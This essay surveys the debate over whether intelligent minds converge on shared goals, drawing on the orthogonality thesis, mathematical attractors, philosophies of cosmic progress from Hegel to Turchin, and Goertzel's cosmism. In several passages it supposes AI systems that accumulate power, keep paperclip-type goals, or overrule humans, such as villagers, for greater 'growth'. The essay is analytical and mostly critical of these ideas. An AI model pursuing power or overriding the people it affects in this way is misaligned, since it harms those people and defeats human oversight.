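# Whether open-ended intelligence converges on common goals such as growth, freedom or richer patterns of existence

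## What the claim says and what would count as convergence

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether intelligent minds tend toward the same goals. Some expect that a mind free to explore, learn and change itself will come to value growth, freedom, joy, complexity or intelligence itself, whatever it valued at the start. Others see no reason why it should. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), contains the best-known statement of their view, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The dispute goes back to old arguments about whether reason leads to the good, and the prospect of machines more capable than people has revived it.

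The usual test case is Bostrom's imagined artificial intelligence whose only fundamental aim is to have as many paperclips as possible in the part of the universe it can affect. Suppose that this machine is far more intelligent than any human and can rewrite every part of itself, including its goal. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could still pursue this goal after a thousand years of study. Someone who believes in convergence expects it to outgrow paperclips at some point and turn to a larger goal, such as growth or freedom.

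### Goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it seeks because it helps to achieve something else. Bostrom gives a good everyday example in a footnote, the tax return. A nurse, a gambler and a violinist may have little in common, yet each files one every year because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of what they care about. If the form were abolished, all three would stop. This suggests a practical test of whether a goal is final, which is to see whether the agent still pursues it when it no longer helps to achieve anything else. The paperclip machine might pursue steel, electricity and a knowledge of metallurgy intensely, but it would drop any of them that no longer led to paperclips.

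The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) describes a final goal as one toward which the agent tailors everything else it does. This description fits an imaginary machine better than a person, because people have many final goals and, as Bostrom admits, often don't know precisely what they are. So a person who seems to have changed her values may only have changed her beliefs about them. Bostrom's example of a real change is an adult who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, correctly predicting that she will come to value the child for its own sake.

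Most of this literature relies on one definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared psychologists' definitions and identified their common features: an individual dealing with an environment, some notion of success, and an ability to learn, since the individual cannot know the whole environment beforehand. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) uses the same wording. The definition requires an agent to have some goal, because its intelligence would otherwise be unobservable, but it doesn't specify which goal, so the paperclip machine's desire for paperclips doesn't count against its intelligence.

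Weinbaum and Veitas quote this definition in *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) in order to criticise it, and treat intelligence as a process in which agents form and transform themselves. If that is what the word means, a system that stayed fixed on paperclips forever would hardly count as intelligent, so part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Anyone who claims that intelligence brings growth therefore needs to say whether they have found this out about intelligent things or whether it is part of what they mean by "intelligent".

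### Attractors

People who expect convergence often borrow the word "attractor" from mathematics, where it means a state, or set of states, that a system moves toward from many different starting points. Two small calculations show what the term implies and what it doesn't.

If you repeatedly halve a number and add 1, the results approach 2 whatever number you start with, because each step halves the distance to 2. Starting from 10 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on. Starting from −100 gives −49, −23.5, −10.75 and so on, approaching 2 from below.

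Another example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x with tanh(2x), where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, maps any number to one between −1 and 1. Starting from 0.1, the rule gives about 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settles at about 0.96. Starting from −0.1, it gives the same numbers with a minus sign and settles at about −0.96. Starting from exactly 0, it stays at 0, but even a tiny change in either direction moves it toward 0.96 or −0.96.

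Both rules have attractors, but only the halving rule has a universal one. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starts that lead to it. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point. MathWorld's *Attractor* adds that one system may have several attractors, each with its own basin. The tanh rule has two attractors, and 0 separates their basins.

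For minds, the starting number stands for the final goals a mind begins with, and the rule stands for whatever learning, reflection and self-modification do to those goals. The strong claim of convergence is that minds behave like the halving rule. But someone who tried the tanh rule only on positive numbers would see them all end at 0.96 and could easily conclude that the attractor is universal. Anyone who studies only human minds, or machines that learned from human writing, risks the same mistake, so evidence for a universal attractor has to come from minds that began with very different goals.

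Some rules never settle on a value. John Milnor's lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) give the example of repeatedly squaring a number and adding 1, which makes the result grow without limit whatever the starting number. This may be closer to what believers in endless growth have in mind, since they usually expect minds to keep moving in a shared direction without reaching an end point. If so, we would need to check whether minds keep moving in the same direction, and their values at a single moment wouldn't show that.

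Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* proposes that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals. In that sense any goal is an attractor among states of the world, but convergence would need an attractor among goals, so that agents which started with other goals came to adopt this one. Armstrong cites a 2008 paper by M. R. Waser that makes a claim of this kind, that certain moralities attract any AI which starts out under some mild constraints.

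### Four ways for minds to end up alike

If a survey of many minds found them all pursuing roughly the same goal, at least four different processes could have produced that result. Showing which one did would require different evidence in each case.

Convergence of means, the least controversial kind, occurs when agents with different final goals seek the same instrumental goals, as the nurse and the gambler do with their tax returns. To test for it, one would give agents unrelated final goals and see whether they gather the same things, then make those things useless and see whether the agents give them up. Armstrong notes that an AI accumulating power would stop if it found a better way to reach its goal. Even a strong pattern of this kind is not evidence of shared ends, since a machine that makes paperclips and one that computes pi may both buy as much electricity as they can.

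Most defenders of convergence care about the claim that minds come to share final goals through thinking and learning. Evidence for it would have to show that the same minds started with different final goals and grew more alike over time, without anyone training or rewarding them toward a particular answer. Armstrong defines convergence as the thesis that every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the present range of human motivations. A population of machines that reflected for a long time and stayed as varied as humanity is now would fail his test. He also argues that the thesis has to hold even when designers see the drift coming and do everything they can to prevent it. Someone who claims only a tendency could reasonably reject that standard, but a claim of universal convergence would have to meet it.

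Selection can produce convergence without any mind changing its goals. If one machine values making copies of itself, another values digits of pi, and the copier and its descendants double in number every year, then after ten years there will be 1,024 copiers and one pi machine. More than 99.9 percent of minds will then value copying, although none has changed its goal. The sign of selection is that individuals and their descendants keep their goals while the proportions shift, and that the shift stops when differences in survival and copying stop.

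Selection and shared means are hard to separate as explanations for convergence. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel responded to Bostrom's argument that because some means are useful for a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Goertzel agreed that such means exist but doubted that the conclusion follows, because he thought it assumes that something like natural selection produced the agents. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AI safety, replied that the ability to plan is enough, since a planner will find the useful means by itself. An experiment could in principle distinguish the two explanations by looking for shared means among agents designed one at a time that never competed.

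The remaining possibility is common origin, meaning similarity that comes from shared ancestry, culture or training data. Bostrom's example is the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to us but whose brains would be hard to tell apart by looking at them. Compared with the full range of possible minds, theirs are very similar. This kind of similarity should be weaker between less related minds, so agreement between two humans is weak evidence for convergence. Agreement between minds with no shared ancestry or data would be much stronger evidence. Bostrom would not be surprised if intelligent aliens cared about food, injury and their offspring. Common ancestry could not explain that similarity to us, so selection would be the natural explanation.

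### Which minds the claim covers

"All minds converge" can be a claim about all possible minds, or about most of the minds that people or evolution are likely to produce. A single machine whose only goal remained making paperclips would refute the first claim but barely weaken the second.

Goertzel's argument depends on this difference. The orthogonality thesis may be true in principle, he told Muehlhauser, "but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He suggested instead an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that intelligence and final goals are closely linked in practice, so that an agent's likelihood of having a given goal depends on how intelligent it is. Armstrong, who defends the orthogonality thesis, similarly separates the question of whether a highly intelligent agent with a given goal could exist from the question of whether humans could build it.

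Mathematicians also distinguish "every" from "nearly every". In *On the Concept of Attractor*, Milnor (1985) observed that his field had no agreed definition of "attractor" and proposed one that ignores exceptional starting points, such as 0 in the tanh rule, which a random draw has no real chance of hitting. His definition requires only that a randomly chosen starting point have some positive chance of reaching the attractor, which is much weaker than what most people take the word to mean. The exact weighting of starting points also matters less for Milnor, because he usually needs to know only whether a set of them has zero weight or more than zero.

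The main difficulty with a claim about "most minds" is deciding how to weight different kinds of minds. Engineers choose which minds to build rather than drawing them at random, and a company with a use for machines with narrow, fixed goals could make exceptions to the claim common. Whether the claim is true therefore depends partly on who builds minds and why, and the answer could change from one century to the next.

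### Growth, freedom and richer patterns as things to measure

A goal described loosely enough fits any behaviour. Legg and Hutter's framework is an example, though they don't intend it as a warning. They wanted it to cover any task, so they made the agent's goal to maximise reward, a signal that indicates how well it is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if it is right. In another setting, it might earn reward by solving a puzzle. They point out that the goal is fixed in a narrow sense but flexible in a broad one, since different settings reward different behaviour. Every agent in the framework has the same goal, but we can't predict what any of them will do from that alone.

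"All minds seek growth" can also be made to fit almost any outcome by stretching the word "growth". It can describe a machine that covers a planet with paperclip factories, a hermit who grows inwardly by giving away everything he owns, or a program that grows more elegant by deleting half its code. Wording also affects how plausible a claim sounds. Armstrong observes that it sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task, though for his purposes the two claims are the same.

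To test the claim, researchers need to choose how to measure each goal before they look at how agents behave. Growth could mean the energy an agent controls, the number of its copies, or the range of tasks it can perform. Agents would rank very differently on these measures. Legg and Hutter remark that if the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Freedom could mean the number of different situations an agent can bring about within a fixed number of steps. For example, a king alone on a chessboard can reach three squares in one move from a corner and eight from the middle.

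Richness of pattern is the hardest goal to define. One possible measure is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the pattern. This is low for a plain stripe but highest for random static, so a universe of noise would count as richer than a universe of symphonies. Another is the time that the shortest program takes to run, which is low for both stripes and static and high only for things that take a long process to produce. That seems closer to what people mean, although it is very hard to compute.

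These measures can conflict. An agent that keeps every option open never commits to the long project that would yield a rich pattern, and a bacterial colony can multiply without gaining much freedom or richness. Evidence that minds seek one of the three is therefore not evidence that they seek the others. A high score also doesn't show that growth or freedom is a final goal, since both are useful for many other things. One test is whether an agent would give up growth if it could achieve its other goals without growing. If a paperclip-making machine would shrink to a single idle chip in exchange for more paperclips than it could ever make, it valued growth only as a means.

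### Prediction and recommendation

The claim that minds will come to seek growth is a prediction, which observations can support or count against. Observations can't establish on their own that minds should seek growth, because that is a recommendation. Writers on this subject easily slip from one claim to the other, especially when they use the word "attractor". Milnor recalls talking to a group of evolutionary biologists who objected strongly to the term because to them it implied a purpose that steers evolution. He had to explain that it describes where typical paths go and does not suggest that anything pulls them there. The term also doesn't imply that the outcome is good, since a population could converge on ruthless copying through selection alone, and we might consider that a disaster.

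The recommendation can also stand without the prediction. Someone may believe that growth is the best thing a mind can pursue, yet expect most minds never to pursue it, and might see that as more reason to argue for it. But people who are relaxed about very intelligent machines because they expect the machines to outgrow bad goals need both claims to be true. The machines must converge, and their common goals must be good for us as well as for them.

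## Philosophies that give mind and the cosmos a direction

Philosophers have long claimed that history, life or the whole universe moves in a particular direction. The eight most relevant here range from Hegel in the 1820s to the Soviet cybernetician Valentin Turchin in the 1970s. They disagree about what is increasing, what causes the increase and whether it ends. Most of them describe the direction of a whole, such as a society or a universe, which doesn't by itself show that the individual minds inside it come to want the same thing.

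### Progress in history and in nature

Hegel (1953), in *Hegel's Philosophy of History*, a translation of his lectures from the 1820s, held that world history is the progress of Spirit in the consciousness of freedom. Spirit is his word for mind as it appears in the whole of human life, including law, religion and the state. To be free, for Hegel, is to depend on nothing external. Spirit has its centre in itself, unlike matter, which gravity draws toward a centre outside itself. People become free by coming to know that they are free. On his account, people in the empires of the East knew only that one person, the despot, was free. The Greeks and Romans knew that some people were free, and kept slaves. The Germanic peoples learned from Christianity that all human beings are free, although they took centuries to carry the principle into law and government.

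In Hegel's account of history, hardly anyone aims at universal freedom. He thought that people act mostly from passion and private interest, and that their actions have results they neither foresee nor intend. He compares this to building a house. Wind fans the fire that melts the iron and water turns the wheels that cut the wood, yet the finished house keeps out wind and rain. In the same way, people's passions build a society whose laws restrain those passions. Julius Caesar fought to protect his own position and honour, and by winning he became sole ruler of Rome, which Hegel believed the times required.

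In Hegel's account, history could have a direction even if nobody changed their final goals. But he also thought that the purpose of history begins as an unconscious instinct and that people gradually become aware of it, which is closer to people converging on a goal through reflection. The whole account depends on his premise that reason governs the world. He told his audience that in an introduction he could only assert the nature of Spirit, and that the proof belonged elsewhere. He also warned that the word "freedom" was infinitely ambiguous without further definition.

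Scholars still argue about whether Hegel's history has an end point. In *The Philosophy of History*, an older translation of his lectures, he calls Europe "absolutely the end of History". Marcuse (1941), in *Reason and Revolution*, thought Hegel had described the end of one class and its form of life, after which history would continue. Harris, in *The surprise of history*, quotes a passage in which Hegel calls America "the country of the future". Barnaba (2023), in *Hegel, the End of History and the Crisis of European Primacy*, criticises the racial hierarchy that puts Europe at the top. The hierarchy also weakens Hegel's account as evidence that history has a single direction, because it's easy to find one after removing the places that don't fit, and Hegel dismissed sub-Saharan Africa and Siberia as outside history before he traced its course.

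Herbert Spencer, an English philosopher of the next generation, looked for a law that would cover nature as well. In *Progress* (1857), he took his model from embryology. German biologists had shown that a seed or an egg starts nearly uniform and becomes an adult by repeatedly dividing into unlike parts. Spencer claimed that the same change, from the homogeneous to the heterogeneous, occurs in the formation of the solar system, the cooling of the Earth and the growth of societies, languages and arts.

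Spencer explained this by arguing that every cause produces more than one effect. Lighting a candle produces heat, light, carbonic acid, water and currents of air, and each of these has several effects of its own. He saw the same process in society. If one member of a tribe is unusually good at making weapons, the others start to get theirs from him, so he improves while they lose the skill. He wants the best mats and fishing gear in exchange, so other people soon specialise too.

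No purpose drives the changes Spencer described. He complained about people who call a change progress only because it makes humans happier, and proposed to study the changes apart from human interests. Yet by the end of the essay he called progress "a beneficent necessity", without having shown that variety is good for anyone. His law of growing variety also doesn't follow from the claim that one cause has many effects, because those effects can leave things more alike. When a hot stone touches a cold one, for example, both settle at the same temperature. Spencer himself noted that cheap rail freight evens out prices. Some of his evidence was racist, such as his ranking of peoples by the proportions of their legs and skulls. He admitted that the fossils known in 1857 couldn't settle whether life as a whole had become more varied, a question that biologists have since found better ways to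 test.

Even if Spencer's law were right, it would count against the idea that minds come to share goals. In a footnote to the 1891 printing, he describes the history of species as perpetual divergence, like the branching of a tree. Minds that followed the same course would become less alike over time. Spencer also concluded, in the chapter *Equilibration* of *First Principles* (1862), that evolution has "an impassable limit", a state of balance that would be followed by dissolution. In an 1880 appendix to the book, he answered critics who had enjoyed a mathematician's parody of his definition, in which evolution starts from an "untalkaboutable, all-alikeness". The parody was fair because "heterogeneity", like "growth", needs a measure.

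### Progress as a task

Unlike Spencer, who thought progress was outside human control, the Russian librarian Nikolai Fedorov thought that nothing good would happen unless people made it happen. His basic question was why the living die, and he answered that they neglect a God-given duty to regulate nature, according to the encyclopedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)*. He proposed a "common task" in which all peoples, religions and sciences would join to bring every dead person back to life. The reunited families would then settle other planets, according to a Google Arts & Culture caption. Leo Tolstoy, who knew Fedorov, told a friend in a letter that the plan was "not as crazy as it sounds", but insisted that he had never shared Fedorov's views. The letter is quoted at the front of *What was man created for?* (1990), the English edition of Fedorov's writings.

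Fedorov found the task in Christianity. Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov distinguished between two almost identical Russian words. *Voskresenie* is resurrection, as when Christ rose from the dead, which people cannot imitate, just as they cannot create something from nothing. *Voskreshenie* is raising somebody else, as Christ raised Lazarus, and Fedorov believed that Christianity gives humanity this work. The motive is a debt to one's ancestors. *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*, an online collection of quotations, includes a passage in which Fedorov wants every person to realise that he is "a son of all the deceased fathers".

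For Fedorov, whether history ends well is up to us. A second encyclopedia entry, also titled *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)*, describes the best outcome as the salvation of everyone, and says that it depends on whether people turn the world from its present false course. Spencer proposed a law, which would be refuted if the universe steadily became more uniform. But if humanity ignored the common task forever, Fedorov could say that people had failed in their duty. He recommends an end for all minds to share, but gives no reason to think that they would arrive at it if left alone.

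Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a provincial schoolteacher who derived the basic equation of rocket flight, treated the task as a forecast again. Gacheva (2019), in *Russian Cosmism in the ideas and the people*, places him and Fedorov in cosmism, a movement that gives intelligent life a role in transforming the universe. In essays such as *The Monism of the Universe* (1925) and *The Will of the Universe* (1928), Tsiolkovsky argued that every atom can feel, very faintly in a stone and vividly in a brain. In his view, atoms outlast bodies and notice no time passing while outside a living thing, so an atom experiences one life directly after another. Because it will eventually live in every kind of creature in the universe, it has a selfish reason to want none of them to suffer.

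Tsiolkovsky believed that any sufficiently advanced civilisation would see this and act on it. Such civilisations would spread from planet to planet, painlessly end forms of life that suffer, and replace them with their own happy and rational descendants. He thought they had already done so across most of the universe and had left Earth alone because a young planet might produce something new. He expected the resulting happiness to last forever.

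Of all these systems, Tsiolkovsky's comes closest to convergence by reflection, because in his theory civilisations with no common history reach the same goal by following the same argument. But the argument fails at an important step. An atom carries no memories or character from one body to the next, so it's hard to see why a person should care about its later experiences as if they were her own. A civilisation could therefore accept the rest of the theory and remain indifferent to suffering elsewhere. Pursuing the shared goal would also be unkind to the creatures that his perfected beings planned to remove, since they would have had no say.

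### Direction without a destination

The French philosopher Henri Bergson admired Spencer when he was young but came to think that Spencer's account of evolution left out change itself. In *Creative Evolution* (1907), he compared Spencer's method to assembling a jigsaw and believing that one has thereby made the picture. Bergson's alternative was the *élan vital*, an impulse that runs through all living things and brings choice and unpredictability into matter. He rejected both the idea that evolution carries out a plan and the idea that it is a machine, because on either view time creates nothing new.

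Bergson thought the impulse branches as it meets the resistance of matter, and he compared it to an artillery shell whose fragments burst in turn. Plants settled into immobility, insects developed instinct and vertebrates developed intelligence. He thought that any harmony between them came from their shared original impulse and that they had no common aim. He gave human beings a special place because the impulse gained its greatest freedom in them, but he denied that evolution had been preparing for them.

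Bergson's main evidence was the eye. Scallops and vertebrates both have complex eyes with a retina, although their common ancestor did not. Bergson doubted that accidental variations could have produced so many matching parts twice. Most biologists now think that natural selection can do this, since each small improvement in vision is useful in itself. Even if Bergson were right, he explained the likeness by an impulse that both lineages share from their common origin, which gives no reason to expect minds without that impulse to resemble ours.

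The English mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead also described a universe that never reaches a final state. In *Process and Reality* (1929), the basic things in the world are brief events of experience, most of them far too simple to be conscious. Each aims at intensity of feeling, for itself and for the future it can affect. Intensity comes from contrast, which means holding different things together while keeping them distinct, as a listener does with the notes of a chord. Repetition and jumbles of unrelated details produce little intensity. God offers each event its best possibilities but can't force it to take them, and neither God nor the world is ever complete.

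Whitehead argued for this aim at intensity in *The Function of Reason* (1929). He said that if only survival counted, nothing would do better than a rock, so something else must explain why fragile, complicated animals appeared. A Darwinian can reply that selection favours whatever leaves descendants, and rocks leave none. Even if the theory were true, we would learn little from it about goals. It gives the aim to the events in an electron as much as to those in a philosopher, so the aim doesn't come from intelligence. Nor does sharing it lead to common goals, since a miser and a saint both consist of such events and want different things.

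### The Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, believed the universe has a destination. His superiors refused to let him publish *The Phenomenon of Man*, which appeared in French in 1955, after his death. In it he argued that all matter has an inner, mental side as well as an outer one, and that the two develop together, so more complex arrangements of matter have more consciousness. He explained the rise of complexity and consciousness by dividing energy into two kinds. "Tangential" energy links a thing to others at its own level, and "radial" energy draws it toward greater complexity and a more unified inner life.

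Teilhard's tree of life branches much as Bergson's does until humans appear. After that, he thought, the branches began to fold back together. Human groups spread over the planet without splitting into separate species, and because the Earth is a sphere, they eventually ran out of room to move apart. They had to meet, trade, interbreed and share ideas. The result was a layer of thought around the globe, the noosphere, which he expected to grow more unified until it reached a final centre he called Omega. He held that individuals would not dissolve into it, because real union makes people more distinct, as friendship or love can. He argued that Omega must already exist, because otherwise it could not draw anything toward it. As a Christian, he identified it with Christ.

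Bergson placed the unity of life at its beginning, which suggests that thinking beings that have gone separate ways will stay apart. Teilhard placed that unity at the end, so on his view they should come together. But he was less certain of this than his admirers sometimes suggest. Near the end of the book he allows that evil may grow along with good, and that humanity may finally divide between those who accept Omega and those who refuse it, which would mean two basins of attraction instead of one.

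The biologist Peter Medawar, who had just shared a Nobel Prize, reviewed the English translation in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1961. He wrote that Teilhard could be excused of dishonesty only because "before deceiving others he has taken great pains to deceive himself". His main complaint was that Teilhard used "energy", "tension" and "force" as metaphors but drew conclusions as if the words still had their meanings from physics. Nobody could measure radial energy or say what would happen differently without it. Medawar also denied that there was scientific evidence for a main line of evolution leading to humans, and thought Teilhard was confused in supposing that evolution defies the tendency of physical systems toward disorder.

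A defender could say that Medawar judged a work of metaphysics by the standards of a laboratory report. The theologian John Haught reads Teilhard in roughly this way in *God After Darwin* (2000), where he argues that evolution calls for a "metaphysics of the future". The strongest defence starts from consciousness. Physics describes from the outside how things act on one another, but we know from our own case that there is also inner experience. Either experience appeared out of nothing once matter became complex enough, or something like it existed in a simple form from the start. Teilhard chose the second answer, which philosophers still defend as panpsychism. Genetics can't refute it, and better tests are whether it is coherent and whether it explains more than its rivals.

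The defence seems to me fair for what Teilhard says about the inner side of matter, though he made it harder to sustain by asking readers to treat the book purely as a scientific treatise.

Panpsychism gives less support to Omega, the single point where Teilhard thinks minds will meet. All matter could have an inner side and still give rise to many rich, separate minds that never agree on anything. To argue for Omega, Teilhard also needs either evidence that minds are coming together, which would again face Medawar's objections, or his religious faith.

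### Levels of control

Turchin tried to describe a similar ascent without any hidden energy or divine centre. His book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), whose title echoes Teilhard's, describes a series of changes he called metasystem transitions. In each one, a new system takes control of several similar systems and forms a larger whole with them. For example, an animal that can move acquires a mechanism that controls its movement in response to stimuli. Later animals have nervous systems that coordinate many such responses, and still later ones can learn, changing their responses through experience. Human thinking controls that learning, and culture in turn controls thinking.

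Trial and error and the survival of whatever works drive the sequence. Turchin set no upper limit, and speculated that people might one day connect their nervous systems directly and achieve a kind of immortality. His scheme is clearer than Teilhard's, but "control" has to cover both a reflex and a legal system, and he chose in hindsight which changes to count as new levels. Bacteria have flourished for billions of years without reaching a higher level, so the sequence describes one route through the history of life and doesn't show that life in general follows it.

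Turchin denied that anyone can deduce values from facts, and he left the choice of a highest goal to the individual. But he added that goals that run against evolution will eventually disappear, while those that contribute to it will last in whatever comes next. If he was right, selection would make goals converge, and we could predict which ones would be common in the distant future.

### Whether the agreement is evidence

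The number of able people who saw a direction in the cosmos is stronger evidence for one the more independently they reached the idea. Suppose that someone starts at even odds, and that a philosopher is twice as likely to announce a cosmic direction if there is one as if there isn't. Eight philosophers who reached the idea independently would raise the odds in favour to 2⁸, or 256 to 1. If seven of them had copied the first, the odds would be only 2 to 1.

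These thinkers' agreement owes much more to borrowing than to independent discovery. As a youth, Tsiolkovsky read in the Moscow library where Fedorov worked, and Fedorov helped him find books. Bergson began as a follower of Spencer. Teilhard read *Creative Evolution* as a young priest in training and credited it with a large part in his thinking, and Whitehead acknowledged Bergson's influence in the preface to *Process and Reality*. The borrowing continues. Prisco (2024), in *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, presents himself and Ben Goertzel as leading exponents of a new cosmism and names Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky as its best-known forerunners.

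Several of these thinkers also started from Christianity. Hegel called freedom God's purpose for the world and said he was translating the language of religion into that of philosophy. Fedorov and Teilhard drew openly on their faith, and Young (2012), in *Russian Cosmists*, covers both the Orthodox and the esoteric background of the Russian movement. The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks*, an essay on cosmism and long-term thinking, remarks that Christianity endlessly produces new variations on its theory of history. Outside Christianity, people often saw history as cyclical. Many Stoics taught that the world endlessly burns and begins again, and Hindu texts describe a decline through four ages before the cycle restarts. The Indian philosopher Sri Aurobindo wrote that consciousness evolves upward, but he went to school and university in England, so his view may not be independent of Christian thought.

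Hegel compared the first traces of Spirit to a germ that already contains the whole tree. Spencer used a similar image, beginning his argument with a seed that grows into a tree. A seed develops reliably because it inherits instructions from ancestors that grew in the same way. As far as anyone knows, history and the universe have no such ancestors, so the comparison assumes the direction it is supposed to illustrate.

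A shared source doesn't make a belief false, and people sometimes borrow an idea because they have checked it and found it convincing. Spencer and Turchin are the most likely to have reached their views independently, since Spencer worked mainly from embryology and Turchin from cybernetics, and neither needed God to drive the process. But the view they share is that some later things are more complex than anything that came before, and someone who thinks a superintelligence could want only paperclips can accept that too.

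## Goertzel's cosmism and the theory of open-ended intelligence

Ben Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build machines with general intelligence, so for him the cosmists' question about where mind is heading is also a question about what to build. He began with a set of values he hoped people would give such machines. Later he connected those values to a theory by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas about how a mind comes to have goals.

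### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, asked what people should want from a "Transcension", his word for technological change so deep that it alters the nature of life and mind. A rule to maximise happiness alone might produce a universe that is a single endless wave of pleasure, with no thought in it. He therefore added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But a mind that maximised only happiness and growth could painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive beings and replace them with better ones, much as Tsiolkovsky's advanced civilisations do. So he added choice, and summed up his Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth as "Maximize happiness, growth and choice".

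These values can conflict, and Goertzel wanted an agent to weigh them against each other. When two beings want incompatible things, he thought the agent should side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. He considered putting choice first, but rejected the idea because it would make a universe in which everyone chose to play video games alone forever acceptable. A superintelligence that followed his rule would consider a village's wish to stay where it is, but might overrule the villagers if something happier and faster-growing could use the land.

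He refined the definitions in a 2009 blog post, *Joy, Growth and Choice*, which later became a book chapter. Growth is the creation of new patterns out of old ones, with enough continuity that the old patterns expand and improve. Joy is the feeling of increasing unity. Choice is the most complicated of the three and the only one that requires individual minds. A child who makes up a new verse for a song she knows is growing in this sense. She feels joy when her friends sing it with her, and she exercises choice because she decided to sing.

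In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), Goertzel writes that nobody can prove cosmism correct and that it is something people "may adopt, or not". He adds that minds far more advanced than ours may find it as silly as every other human philosophy. The book opens with ten convictions about the future, including one that new ethical systems will emerge based on spreading joy, growth and freedom. But Giulio Prisco, who drafted the list, explained that "will" expresses an intention rather than a claim that these things are inevitable.

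In the 2004 essay, Goertzel also called joy, growth and choice "universal attractors", meaning patterns that arise in many different complex systems. He predicted that an AI which kept rewriting itself would be more likely to retain an abstract principle like his own than a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans", and he suggested testing this on simple self-modifying programs. But he wrote that he had "no idea how to assess the probabilities" that minds would end up in the same state whatever people did. He admitted that the choice of ethical premises is not a rational one, and that he was projecting modern American culture onto the future.

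Even if Goertzel wins the bet, that won't establish convergence, because the bet concerns whether an AI keeps a principle that someone has already given it. A mind that never had the principle might never acquire it. He expected a lust for power to survive self-modification too, because it is also simple and abstract. He allowed that a power-hungry AI might be an attractor, but doubted that many AIs would start in its basin. The outcome would then depend on where an AI starts, as it does with the tanh rule. If research showed that power-hungry AI was a likely result, he favoured building a stable machine to hold back dangerous technology and keep human life much as it is, an option he nicknamed "AI Big Brother".

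### Where a child's goals come from

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas criticise Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence because it assumes there is already an agent, a separate environment, and a goal that determines which situations are good. A newborn has needs and reflexes, but she has to find out what her body can do, what the things around her are, and what she wants from them. Weinbaum and Veitas point out that a baby learns to talk even though nothing she says at first is clear. They conclude that general intelligence starts before problem-solving, when the problems take shape.

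They argue that giving the agent a more general goal wouldn't help. A "universal goal" that included every possible goal would be absurd, because any action that served some of them would obstruct others. The usual picture also leaves out environments that contain other agents whose goals are still forming. A child and her parents, for example, learn what each other's wants are at the same time, and all of them change in the process.

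Weinbaum and Veitas draw on the French philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Gilles Deleuze to describe how goals form. Simondon started from individuation, the process that forms individuals, whereas people usually follow Aristotle in starting from finished individuals with definite properties and treating their formation as secondary. He thought of an individual as a fairly stable phase in a longer process of change, one that still contains tensions that can set off the next change. Deleuze held that the mind and the world it experiences take shape together, so neither comes first.

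Suppose a baby cries and her parents can't tell why. In Simondon's terms this is an incompatibility, because each side poses a problem for the other. The parents try feeding, rocking and changing her, and after some weeks one kind of cry comes to mean hunger and another tiredness. This pattern makes new behaviour possible, such as crying in order to get fed, which then changes the pattern again. Weinbaum and Veitas call this step-by-step process transduction. They write it as a chain of structures and operations, S₁ → O₁ → S₂ → O₂ and so on, in which each structure limits what can happen next and each operation alters the structure. They compare it to a computer program that rewrites its own code as it runs.

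Individuation therefore differs from self-organisation, which Weinbaum and Veitas note usually means that a system moves toward attractors in a space whose shape is already fixed. In individuation the space can change too, including the number of variables that describe the system. This is as if the halving rule changed every few steps, depending on the numbers it had produced so far. The numbers might still settle down, but nothing guarantees it, and two sequences that had been approaching each other could separate again.

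Weinbaum and Veitas use "sense-making" to mean the process by which a world of distinct things comes to exist for a mind, as when a child learns to tell her mother from other people and, years later, a promise from a guess. The term comes from the enactive approach in cognitive science, whose supporters hold that a living thing makes sense of a situation according to how the situation affects the survival of its identity. Weinbaum and Veitas argue instead that sense-making begins before there is a settled identity to protect, and that it involves breaking up old structures as well as building new ones. In their view, most individuals have a "fluid identity", a series of organisations that each keep most of the parts of the one before. A child changes little from one week to the next, but by forty she may want almost nothing she wanted at two.

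The parts of a system coordinate when they adjust to one another while staying distinct. They can do this by interacting more often with parts they work well with, as guests at a multilingual party drift toward people they understand. They can also restrict their own behaviour to suit each other, as a parent and child do when they learn to take turns in conversation. Weinbaum and Veitas see open-ended intelligence wherever coordination increases in this way, whether in a brain, a beehive or a society.

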